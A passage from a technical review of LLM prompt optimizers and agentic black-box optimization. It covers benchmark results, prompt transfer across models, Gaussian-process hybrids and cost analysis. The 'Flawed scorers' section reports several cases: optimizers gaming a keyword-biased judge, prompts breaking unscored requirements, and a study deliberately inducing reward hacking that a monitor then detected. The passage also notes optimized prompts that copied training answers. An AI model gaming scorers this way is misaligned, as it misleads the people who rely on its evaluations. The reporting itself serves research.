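OPRO helped Gemini Pro, the strongest model, but three of the four Llama and Mistral models did better with the plain instruction. For Llama 2 70B, OPRO produced "The correlation is present", which scored 11 points lower than the plain instruction. The search would probably have kept that instruction if it had been a candidate. The results also depended on how a person worded the meta-prompt. With Llama 2 13B, accuracy ranged from 10.4% to 31.2% across four versions. OPRO took about 21 hours with Gemini Pro, compared with four hours for the plain instruction.

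These models are obsolete, but newer optimizers don't always beat a plain instruction either. In *MAGE* (2026), a fixed prompt for step-by-step maths averaged 70.0% over five runs, higher than every optimizer that revised prompts by reflecting on mistakes. MIPROv2 started from 71.1% and finished at 68.9%, although its results varied so much between runs that the drop could be due to chance.

Lumer and colleagues tested whether a person could have written the useful rules directly. They took GEPA's best prompt, removed the answers it had copied from training tasks and kept general rules, such as giving each claim its own citation. On 100 test tasks, this shorter prompt gained 0.047 and the full prompt 0.083. Neither the difference between them nor the shorter prompt's gain was significant. The comparison also favours the person, because the rules came from GEPA's prompt. On the MATH-500 problems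 discussed earlier, GEPA did better than a prompt improved by hand, so a search can find something that a person misses.

Random changes can also do well. In the chess study, trying random sets of worked examples produced the same average gain as GEPA, mostly because it helped Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite so much, though GEPA helped more models. But Lesort and colleagues ran each optimizer with its recommended settings, so the budgets weren't equal.

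Another alternative to searching is to analyse the mistakes once. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, gave a coding agent the records of earlier attempts by GPT-5.4-mini. The agent wrote programs to count the failures, read some of the worst attempts and then wrote one new prompt without testing it. In one case, it found that 123 of the model's 284 calls to a tool were exact duplicates.

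Across four benchmarks, these prompts raised accuracy by an average of 16.6 points, compared with 10.9 for GEPA and 5.3 for SkillOpt, when all the methods used the same fixed set of tasks. GEPA did better on spreadsheet tasks, scoring 60.7% against 51.3%. Each benchmark had only 40 to 50 test tasks, so individual results are imprecise. Excluding the cost of collecting the earlier attempts, the analysis cost about $1.60 per prompt, less than a twentieth of the cost of SkillOpt's search. When GEPA and SkillOpt also received separate validation data, the single analysis still led on two of the four benchmarks.

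### How much do repeated runs differ?

The random choices in a search can change its result by several points. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) repeated GEPA with up to three random seeds on four tasks. The final scores had standard deviations of 0.8 to 4.7 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and 2.2 to 5.1 points with Qwen3 8B. Some GEPA variants seemed to fail badly in a first run with Qwen3 but came within a few points of ordinary GEPA when repeated.

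If two equally good optimizers each have a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7

A lead of five points on one task after one run each is therefore weak evidence. Averaging over six independent tasks shrinks the 5.7 to about 2.3, so luck is unlikely to explain GEPA's average lead of about seven points over MIPROv2. Agrawal and colleagues also kept the two methods' budgets within about 10% of each other, so extra evaluations don't explain the lead.

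Some gains are quite repeatable. All three GEPA runs improved the research agent on new topics. On the chess puzzles, the standard deviation was below two points for all but one combination of model and optimizer.

### Does a prompt work on another model?

A prompt that improves one model's performance can worsen another's. Marchenko and Somov took the four prompts that had significantly helped Gemma 3 12B on its worst group and tested them unchanged on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains carried over to either model, and three of the eight results were significant losses. Selection bias alone would make the gains shrink towards zero, so the losses suggest that the prompts had adapted to Gemma's particular errors.

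Larger comparisons found less extreme results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimized prompts between 11 models on a language-understanding task, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%. In the chess study, 31 of 49 transfers raised average accuracy and 16 lowered it. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which had the largest gain on its own model, made five of seven other models worse.

By contrast, the chess prompt for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, helped all seven others. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 14.5% to 17.6%, while the best optimizer run on DeepSeek itself reached 16.3%. Lesort and colleagues chose which prompts to transfer by their scores on the same test puzzles, which may have inflated these results slightly.

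Other studies also found that prompts optimized with one model can help another. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) used visual feedback to optimize prompts for three image-reading models. When these prompts were moved to Qwen3.5-4B, all three beat a prompt that TextGrad had optimized for that model, by 1.2 to 2.8 points on average across eight benchmarks. The prompt that the visual-feedback method optimized directly for Qwen3.5-4B was still the best. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports that instructions learned with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the larger Pro model's score from 72.5% to 80% on one family of tasks.

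How well an optimized prompt transfers to another model may depend on the kind of instruction it contains. *APO-DD* (2026) optimized prompts for Qwen3.5-9B to identify which messages in a group chat belong together. The optimized task descriptions mostly still helped when used with Gemma-4-12B. Another set of optimized prompts had consistently helped Qwen but often did worse than the starting prompts on Gemma.

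New versions of a model raise the same problem. In *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025), prompts optimized for GPT-3.5 Turbo still beat default prompts by 1.3 to 3.3 points on GPT-4o, but optimizing them again for GPT-4o often reduced the gain. *Prompt Migration* (2025) cites OpenAI's warning, in its guide to GPT-4.1, that older prompts may fail because the new model follows instructions more literally. Testing an old prompt on a new model is comparatively cheap. Marchenko and Somov spent less than $2.50 per benchmark to check the relevant prompts on a second model.

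### Long prompts and narrow rules

An optimizer that sees a few mistakes at a time can easily add a rule for each one. Fu and colleagues give the example of a counting prompt with the rule "When the input mentions tomatoes, count them as vegetables, not fruits." The rule may fix one training question but is useless for most others, while a broader rule, such as listing every item before counting, applies to all the questions.

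In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded an agent's prompt from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks and to 195 after a second. Much of the new text consisted of lessons for individual tasks, and what the agent had learned from the first set hurt its performance on the second. *ESPO* (2026) reports that even when GEPA started from a strong prompt, it kept adding minor rules while accuracy stagnated.

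The research agent's prompts grew from 1,069 to 3,611 words in total, and nearly half of the new text paired training questions with their answers. This apparent cheating seems to have brought little benefit, since the prompts gained 0.090 on the exact training questions and 0.079 on new topics. The copied answers also couldn't explain the larger validation gain, because the validation tasks covered different topics from the training tasks.

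The text still made the prompt harder to read. The optimized agent also used 32% more tokens per query in a test of six queries, mostly because it read more source material.

Optimization doesn't always lengthen prompts. In *CAPO* (2025), initial prompts for Llama 3.3 70B averaged 32 tokens. The final ones averaged 29 with the genetic version of EvoPrompt, 46 with OPRO and 738 with another optimizer, PromptWizard. The prompts behind the largest gain on chess puzzles averaged 930 characters, while the winning GEPA prompts for other models averaged 2,109 to 3,626.

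TextReg (Fu and colleagues) discards criticism that applies only to particular examples and steers revisions towards shorter, broader rules. Its prompts beat the fixed step-by-step prompt in 21 of the 24 comparisons on new tasks and models.

### Flawed scorers

More test questions don't help if the score measures the wrong thing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer whose prompts were scored by a language model that favoured certain keywords. The optimizer raised the score by rewriting a prompt so that every explanation began with a meaningless standard passage full of those keywords. The judge had itself been tuned on only 15 directories, where it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 code repositories, it agreed only 51.9% of the time.

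A scorer can also leave out a requirement. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, optimized prompts for questions that required an answer in JSON with valid citations, but scored only the answer. On HotPotQA, GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad raised accuracy by 21 to 34 points, while the share of responses with valid citations fell by 11 to 42 points.

Most of the damage occurred because the new prompts led the model to reason before writing the JSON, so many responses hit the 200-token limit before reaching an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, these failures disappeared and accuracy rose further. Among complete responses, the prompts had hardly affected the citations. However, the reasoning before the JSON still broke the required format, which would be a problem for any program that expected only JSON.

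In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) deliberately gave GEPA flawed scorers on three tasks. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the scorer rewarded that answer. In another, the scorer rewarded the model for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user seemed to trust AI. GEPA generally found prompts that raised the flawed score but made the answers worse by the standard the researchers cared about.

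However, the prompts that caused frequent cheating usually described it in plain language. A monitoring model detected the cheating more reliably in these prompts than in the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning on the same scores. When another language model deleted the instructions that described cheating, cheating fell and the answers improved.

This makes a flawed scorer easier to catch with prompt optimization than with training, where the strategy is hidden in the weights. The experiments made the task easier than it might be in practice, because in most runs the optimizer was explicitly told to look for exploits, and the model that cleaned up the prompts was told which exploit to remove.

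## What do code, tools and classical optimizers add?

A language model that proposes candidates directly has to spot trends, do arithmetic, remember earlier attempts and write the next candidate, all as text. It is unreliable at several of these jobs that ordinary software does well. An agent can hand those jobs to software before it chooses a candidate.

Chen and colleagues write one round of direct proposal as

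history → candidate → score

and one round of an agentic search as

history → action 1 → … → action K → candidate → score

In each round, the language model decides which actions to take and how many. After 50 results, for example, it might fit a regression in Python, find that three of twelve variables explain most of the variation, and then change only those three. Hybrids such as Centaur and LLMNN also combine a language model with other software, but their designers fix in advance what each part does.

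### One benchmark for five kinds of task

AgenticBBO-Bench, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, has 77 tasks in five families.

| Family | Tasks | Candidate | Starting + new evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark functions (BBOB) | 24 | unnamed numbers | 20 + 100 |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 25 | settings of a learning program | 5 + 25 |
| Database tuning | 6 | settings of a database server | 50 + 200 |
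| Chip placement | 12 | positions of 32 circuit blocks | 50 + 200 |
| Molecule design (GuacaMol) | 10 | a molecule written as text | 50 + 200 |

To make the families comparable, the benchmark converts each best-so-far value y into a quality q(y). The quality is 0 at b, the best starting value, and usually 0.6 at r, the value that Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process reaches by the end of the same budget. On tuning and placement tasks, where nobody knows the optimum, a value above r has the quality

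q(y) = 1 − 0.4·exp(−1.5(y − r)/(r − b))

A method that improves on the start by twice as much as the Gaussian process therefore ends at 0.91. Quality rises linearly from 0.6 at r to 1 at the known optimum on benchmark functions, and from the start to the top score on molecules. The final mark is 70% average quality over the run and 30% quality at the end, so it rewards a fast start, which suits methods with prior knowledge.

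The table shows the results with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the language model. TuRBO is a local form of Bayesian optimization that searches a region around the best point, widening it after successes and shrinking it after failures.

| Method | Functions | Hyperparameters | Databases | Chips | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct proposal | 0.460 | 0.519 | 0.388 | 0.465 | 0.565 |
| Agent | 0.661 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.544 | 0.840 |
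| Gaussian process | 0.497 | 0.432 | 0.531 | 0.527 | – |
| TuRBO | 0.592 | 0.387 | 0.660 | 0.438 | – |
| CMA-ES | 0.484 | 0.361 | 0.499 | 0.311 | – |
| Random search | 0.216 | 0.273 | 0.219 | 0.106 | – |

The agent beat direct proposal in every family, by an average of 30%. The largest gains were on functions and molecules, and the smallest was on hyperparameters, where good first guesses already do well. The agent also worked in one continuing session with its own files, so running code may not explain the whole gain.

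The agent's results against classical methods were more mixed. It led clearly on functions and hyperparameters, but its lead over the Gaussian process in chip placement was only 0.017, with two runs per task. It lost to TuRBO by 0.135 on databases. The database scores come from a model fitted to measurements of real servers, and according to the task description, a setting's real meaning may not match its importance in that model. This may have made prior knowledge less useful.

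The molecule result is weak evidence about search ability, because the two specialized classical methods, which scored only 0.127 and 0.054, had no access to the task description. In one task, the prompt included the structures of camphor and menthol and stated that the score measures similarity to both. That information gives a large head start over a method without it.

### Seven models as the agent

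Chen and colleagues also ran seven language models as agents on one task from each family. The last column is the average of the five scores.

| Model | Hyperparameters | Database | Molecule | Function | Chip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.617 | 0.501 | 0.642 | 0.664 | 0.534 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.572 | 0.299 | 0.823 | 0.552 | 0.673 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.600 | 0.193 | 0.820 | 0.505 | 0.443 | 0.51 |
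| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.616 | 0.364 | 0.821 | 0.608 | 0.125 | 0.51 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.526 | 0.134 | 0.823 | 0.411 | 0.275 | 0.43 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.596 | 0.032 | 0.814 | 0.329 | 0.239 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.509 | 0.039 | 0.817 | 0.159 | 0.315 | 0.37 |
| Gaussian process | 0.585 | 0.432 | 0.343 | 0.572 | 0.531 | 0.49 |

Price was a poor predictor of performance. GPT-6 Astra costs much more per task than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but scored only 0.007 higher, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with one run per task.

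The Gaussian process beat three of the seven agents on average across all five tasks, and six of them when the molecule task is excluded. On the other four tasks, it averaged 0.53, compared with 0.58 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.52 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 0.44 or less for the other five agents. A capable model with access to code therefore doesn't always search better than a standard program that costs almost nothing to run.

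### Does a Gaussian process help the agent?

To remedy this, Chen and colleagues let the agent use that standard program on eight tasks, with four runs each. The plain agent averaged 0.589. Adding a tool that suggested candidates from a Gaussian process gave an average of 0.574, and adding further tools for predictions, diagnostics and control of the search region gave 0.538.

Suggestions raised the score on three tasks and lowered it on five, with changes between −0.15 and +0.18. The average drop of 0.015 is well within this variation, so the averages don't show that suggestions do harm, only that the tools brought no general benefit. One reason may be that the agents kept writing their own analyses. With all the tools available, they used only Python in 35% of rounds, and both Python and the Gaussian process in another 17%. On one chip, the agent fitted a simple linear model to earlier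 layouts, used it to construct a new placement, and improved its best quality from 0.55 to 0.66 within four evaluations.

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* reaches a more favourable conclusion. Its agent, Sara, uses a program called lenz, which fits a Gaussian process surrogate to all the results so far. Sara can request candidates, predictions or a check of the surrogate's fit, and can change the search region or the acquisition function. Sara then accepts, changes or ignores the suggested candidates. The table compares Sara with Ax, an established package for Bayesian optimization, and with LLAMBO, in a version that proposes candidates directly. The numbers are typical remaining distances from the optimum over ten runs, so lower is better.

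| Task | Evaluations | Ax | LLAMBO | Sara, Opus 4.8 | Sara, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann, 6 variables | 100 | 0.012 | 1.08 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Ackley, 10 variables | 150 | 4.3 | 17.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Ackley, 20 variables | 200 | 6.5 | 17.7 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| Suzuki reaction | 40 | 1.3 | 38.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig reaction | 40 | 7.4 | 38.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Neural network tuning (Dionis) | 80 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

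On the first three tasks, which came without a description, Sara with Opus 4.8 was about level with Ax. It did better on the reactions, where the prompt named the chemistry. However, the reactions were simulated with formulas, and the researchers placed each formula's single peak where textbook chemistry would put it, such as 70 °C and a mild base for the Suzuki reaction. The model's prior knowledge was therefore correct by construction.

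To measure how much the Gaussian process helped, the researchers removed lenz's predictions and suggestions but left the agent its instructions and a command line. This version still did better than LLAMBO, and on the reactions and the network tuning it finished about as well as the full system. On constrained Hartmann, the agent wrote its own Gaussian process in Python without any numerical library.

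The version without suggestions also recognized some standard functions, although the researchers had renamed the variables and moved the optimum. It identified the ten-variable Ackley function in all ten runs and the six-variable Hartmann function in four. The functions in AgenticBBO-Bench are just as public, so recognition may explain part of the agent's lead over TuRBO on that benchmark.

On random functions with 4 to 16 variables, which no model could have seen before, the full system was clearly better at every size. This is the strongest evidence for the tools, but the functions were drawn from a Gaussian process, which is the most favourable case for them. The two studies suggest that a surrogate helps most when the objective is smooth and unfamiliar and its variables interact, and that it adds little when the agent can already tell from names or simple patterns where to look.

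Sara can also use its control over lenz to change the problem partway through an optimization, which these scores don't measure. In one demonstration, Sara was minimizing a simulated model's loss under a limit on computing power when the user asked for the whole trade-off between loss and computing power. Sara made computing power a second objective, changed the limits and the acquisition function, and kept all the earlier results. With a conventional optimizer, a person would have had to make these changes.

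### Names and advice

On six real-world tasks, Chen and colleagues compared an agent given only anonymous variables, such as x₁ and x₂, with one given the task and the real variable names. The average score was 0.465 for the first and 0.595 for the second. Some of this gain may come from the format of the numbers, because the anonymous version also rescaled every setting to between 0 and 1, which hid units and categories.

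Adding expert advice about how the settings work lowered the average slightly, to 0.569. It helped on two tasks and hurt on two others.

In an artificial test, advice helped the agent only when it named the right variables. The test used three functions of twelve variables, only four of which had any effect. The agent scored 0.685 without advice and 0.872 when the prompt correctly named the four variables and described the function's shape. When the description was correct but the four names were wrong, it scored 0.682. That is almost the same as with no advice, which suggests that the agent could partly recover from the wrong names by looking at the scores.

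### Handing over to a classical optimizer

If a language model contributes mostly prior knowledge, it may not be needed for the whole search. Chen and colleagues tested this on two benchmark functions and two hyperparameter tasks. The language model agent chose roughly the first third of the new candidates, and a classical method then chose the rest, starting from all the results so far.

| Who searches | Score |
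|---|---|
| Agent, then TuRBO | 0.570 |
| Agent throughout | 0.569 |
| Agent, then simple local search | 0.533 |
| Agent, then Gaussian process | 0.524 |
| Gaussian process, with its settings chosen by the agent | 0.516 |
| Optimizer written in advance by the agent | 0.501 |
| TuRBO throughout | 0.475 |
| Gaussian process throughout | 0.451 |

Switching to TuRBO did not worsen the results and cut model calls by about two-thirds. TuRBO did much better after the agent's start than from the original starting points, so the agent had found regions worth searching more closely. The choice of successor to the agent seems to matter, since an ordinary Gaussian process, which searches the whole space, did less well. But with four tasks and four runs of each, the ranking of the three successors is uncertain. AssayLoop, the gene-selection system, similarly replaces its language model after three rounds.

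If the agent writes a reusable optimizer in advance, the search needs no model calls, but the results varied widely. One program for hyperparameter tuning scored 0.607 on the tasks used to develop it and 0.279 on new ones, while two others scored about 0.53 on the new tasks.

### Limiting the harm from bad proposals

A fixed handover works badly if the language model's early proposals are poor. *LLINBO* describes three ways to combine a language model with a Gaussian process that limit the damage even useless proposals can do.

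The first, Transient, gradually shifts from the language model to the Gaussian process. In round t, the software uses the Gaussian process's candidate with probability pₜ, which rises towards 1, and the language model's otherwise. The expected number of language model calls is the sum of 1 − pₜ over all rounds, so a user can set it in advance.

Justify gets a candidate from the language model in every round and checks it before evaluating it. The software accepts the candidate only if its upper confidence bound is within a tolerance ψₜ of the highest bound anywhere in the search space. For example, if the highest bound is 8.0 and the tolerance is 0.5, a candidate with a bound of 7.7 is accepted, while one with a bound of 7.2 is replaced by the Gaussian process's choice. The tolerance shrinks as results accumulate.

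The third method, Constrained, assumes that the proposal may score above the surrogate's highest predicted mean. The software samples several plausible scores for the proposal from the Gaussian process and keeps those above that level. It adds each one to a separate copy of the data as if it were a real result, then averages the resulting predictions. This raises the predictions around the proposal and steers the search there. If none of the sampled scores is high enough, the software ignores the proposal.

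The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between the best possible score and the score of the candidate actually evaluated. For Justify, the argument is short. If the confidence bounds hold, the optimum's true score is at most the highest upper bound, which is at most μ(x) + βσ(x) + ψₜ for an accepted candidate x. The candidate's own score is at least μ(x) − βσ(x). The regret is therefore at most

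2βσ(x) + ψₜ

The first term is the usual regret bound for Bayesian optimization, so the language model can add at most ψₜ. If the tolerances over T rounds sum to at most a constant multiple of √T, the extra regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. Transient has a similar guarantee when the expected number of model proposals grows no faster than √T.

The "no harm" guarantee applies to long runs, so the language model can still make a short search worse. With pₜ = 1 − 1/√t, which satisfies the condition, the language model would choose about 19 of the first 100 candidates but about 9 of the first 25. A laboratory with 25 experiments could therefore waste about a third of them. The proof also assumes that the kernel suits the objective, which nobody can verify for a new problem.

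### What training adds

Another approach is to train the language model to search. *SemanticOpt* trains Qwen 3.5 (27 billion parameters) on more than 100,000 optimization runs by HEBO, a strong Bayesian optimizer. For each artificial problem, *SemanticOpt* ran HEBO with three kinds of surrogate and kept the most successful run. Half the training data included a description of the problem. Training took about two and a half days on four high-end GPUs.

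The researchers then tested the model on nine benchmarks, from aircraft wing shapes to cookie recipes. On their scale, 1 is the optimum and 0 is a typical random candidate. After 25 evaluations, the average score was 0.904 for SemanticOpt, 0.822 for the untrained Qwen model, 0.872 for HEBO with a Gaussian process and 0.889 for GPT-5.4.

Most of the gain over the untrained model came from three simulation benchmarks. On wing shapes, for example, the score rose from 0.462 to 0.797. Training slightly lowered the scores on chemical reactions and network designs, the two benchmarks with only categorical choices. GPT-5.4 beat SemanticOpt on six of the nine benchmarks, though it may have memorized the public data that several of these use.

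Starting optimizers from the same candidates makes it possible to compare how well they search, regardless of how good their own first guesses are. SemanticOpt was given GPT-5.4's first five candidates on benchmarks where GPT-5.4 had done better, and it overtook GPT-5.4 by the end, so training had improved the search itself. But on one hyperparameter benchmark, HEBO with a Gaussian process did just as well from the same five candidates. For a problem with ordinary numerical settings, passing a general model's first guesses to HEBO may work about as well without any training.

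SemanticOpt's remaining advantage is that it can read new information during the search. Its results improved when it received training curves, related recipes or a summary of a relevant paper. But training can damage prior knowledge. A 9-billion-parameter version made much worse first guesses after training than before.

### Agents without a classical optimizer

A standard Gaussian process is harder to apply to molecules and proteins, because candidates are structures rather than lists of numbers. *Purely Agent-Driven Black-Box Optimization for Biological Design* (Maus, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses no classical optimizer. Its system, PABLO, divides the work among language models with different prompts. An Explorer reads 20 earlier candidates, good and bad, and proposes new ones. A Planner writes strategies, such as replacing an unstable chemical group, and records how often each has worked.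 Workers apply these strategies to promising candidates until three attempts in a row bring no improvement. Ordinary code removes invalid molecules and repeats before they use up evaluations.

On ten GuacaMol tasks with 10,000 evaluations each, PABLO scored a total of 7.44 out of 10. The best of the older methods, a genetic algorithm that edits molecular graphs, scored 5.73. More than half of this lead comes from one task, on which PABLO scored 0.95 and the genetic algorithm scored 0. Almost every molecule scores exactly zero on that task, and PABLO also made no progress at first. Maus and colleagues then had it test random molecules until one scored above zero, a step that could help other methods too.

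PABLO received only molecules and scores in these runs. In a separate comparison, its total score rose from 7.35 to 8.06 when the prompt also described the goal, and it reached a perfect score on two tasks. This supports the suspicion that task descriptions explain much of the agent's success with molecules in AgenticBBO-Bench.

Every part of PABLO contributed. Results got worse without the Explorer, and a fixed set of ten strategies did somewhat worse than the Planner's changing ones. The team also made and tested 20 peptides that PABLO had designed to kill bacteria. Several showed little or no activity despite good predicted scores, but for each of the 11 target species, at least one peptide worked well.

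### When are model calls worth their cost?

A PABLO run with 20,000 evaluations took about 100 hours and used 19.2 million tokens, which would cost about $8 at public prices. Maus and colleagues estimated the same costs for other methods that use language models.

| Method | Cost per run | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| LLAMBO | $157 | 100 |
| BOPRO, larger model | $71 | 200 |
| MOLLEO | $20 | 50 |
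| PABLO | $8 | 100 |
| BOPRO, smaller model | $2.36 | 50 |
| AlphaEvolve | $0.19 | 1 |

AlphaEvolve uses little compute because its language model only occasionally rewrites the program that generates the candidates. PABLO found better molecules but needed about 18 seconds per evaluation.

Comparisons at equal numbers of evaluations leave out computing costs. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* suggests subtracting both evaluation and computing costs from the value of the final result, but its own comparisons count only evaluations. In its tests, GPT-5.5 used 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as Opus 4.8.

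A simple calculation shows when an agent pays for itself. Suppose it needs nₐ evaluations to reach a target and a classical method needs a larger number, n_c. Each evaluation costs e, the agent's model calls cost m per candidate, and the classical method's own computing costs almost nothing. The agent is cheaper if

nₐ(e + m) < n_c·e, or e > m·nₐ/(n_c − nₐ)

If the agent spends $3 on each candidate and needs 20 evaluations where the classical method needs 30, it saves money once an evaluation costs more than $6, as most laboratory experiments easily do. If it needs 27 evaluations, the threshold rises to $27. If it needs all 30, it costs more than the classical method whatever the price of an evaluation.

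The same formula applies to time. If PABLO needed half as many evaluations as a fast classical method, it would finish sooner only if each evaluation took more than 18 seconds. Software computes GuacaMol's scores quickly, so a simple genetic algorithm could test far more than 20,000 molecules in PABLO's 100 hours. A comparison at equal numbers of evaluations doesn't show which method would be ahead after equal time.
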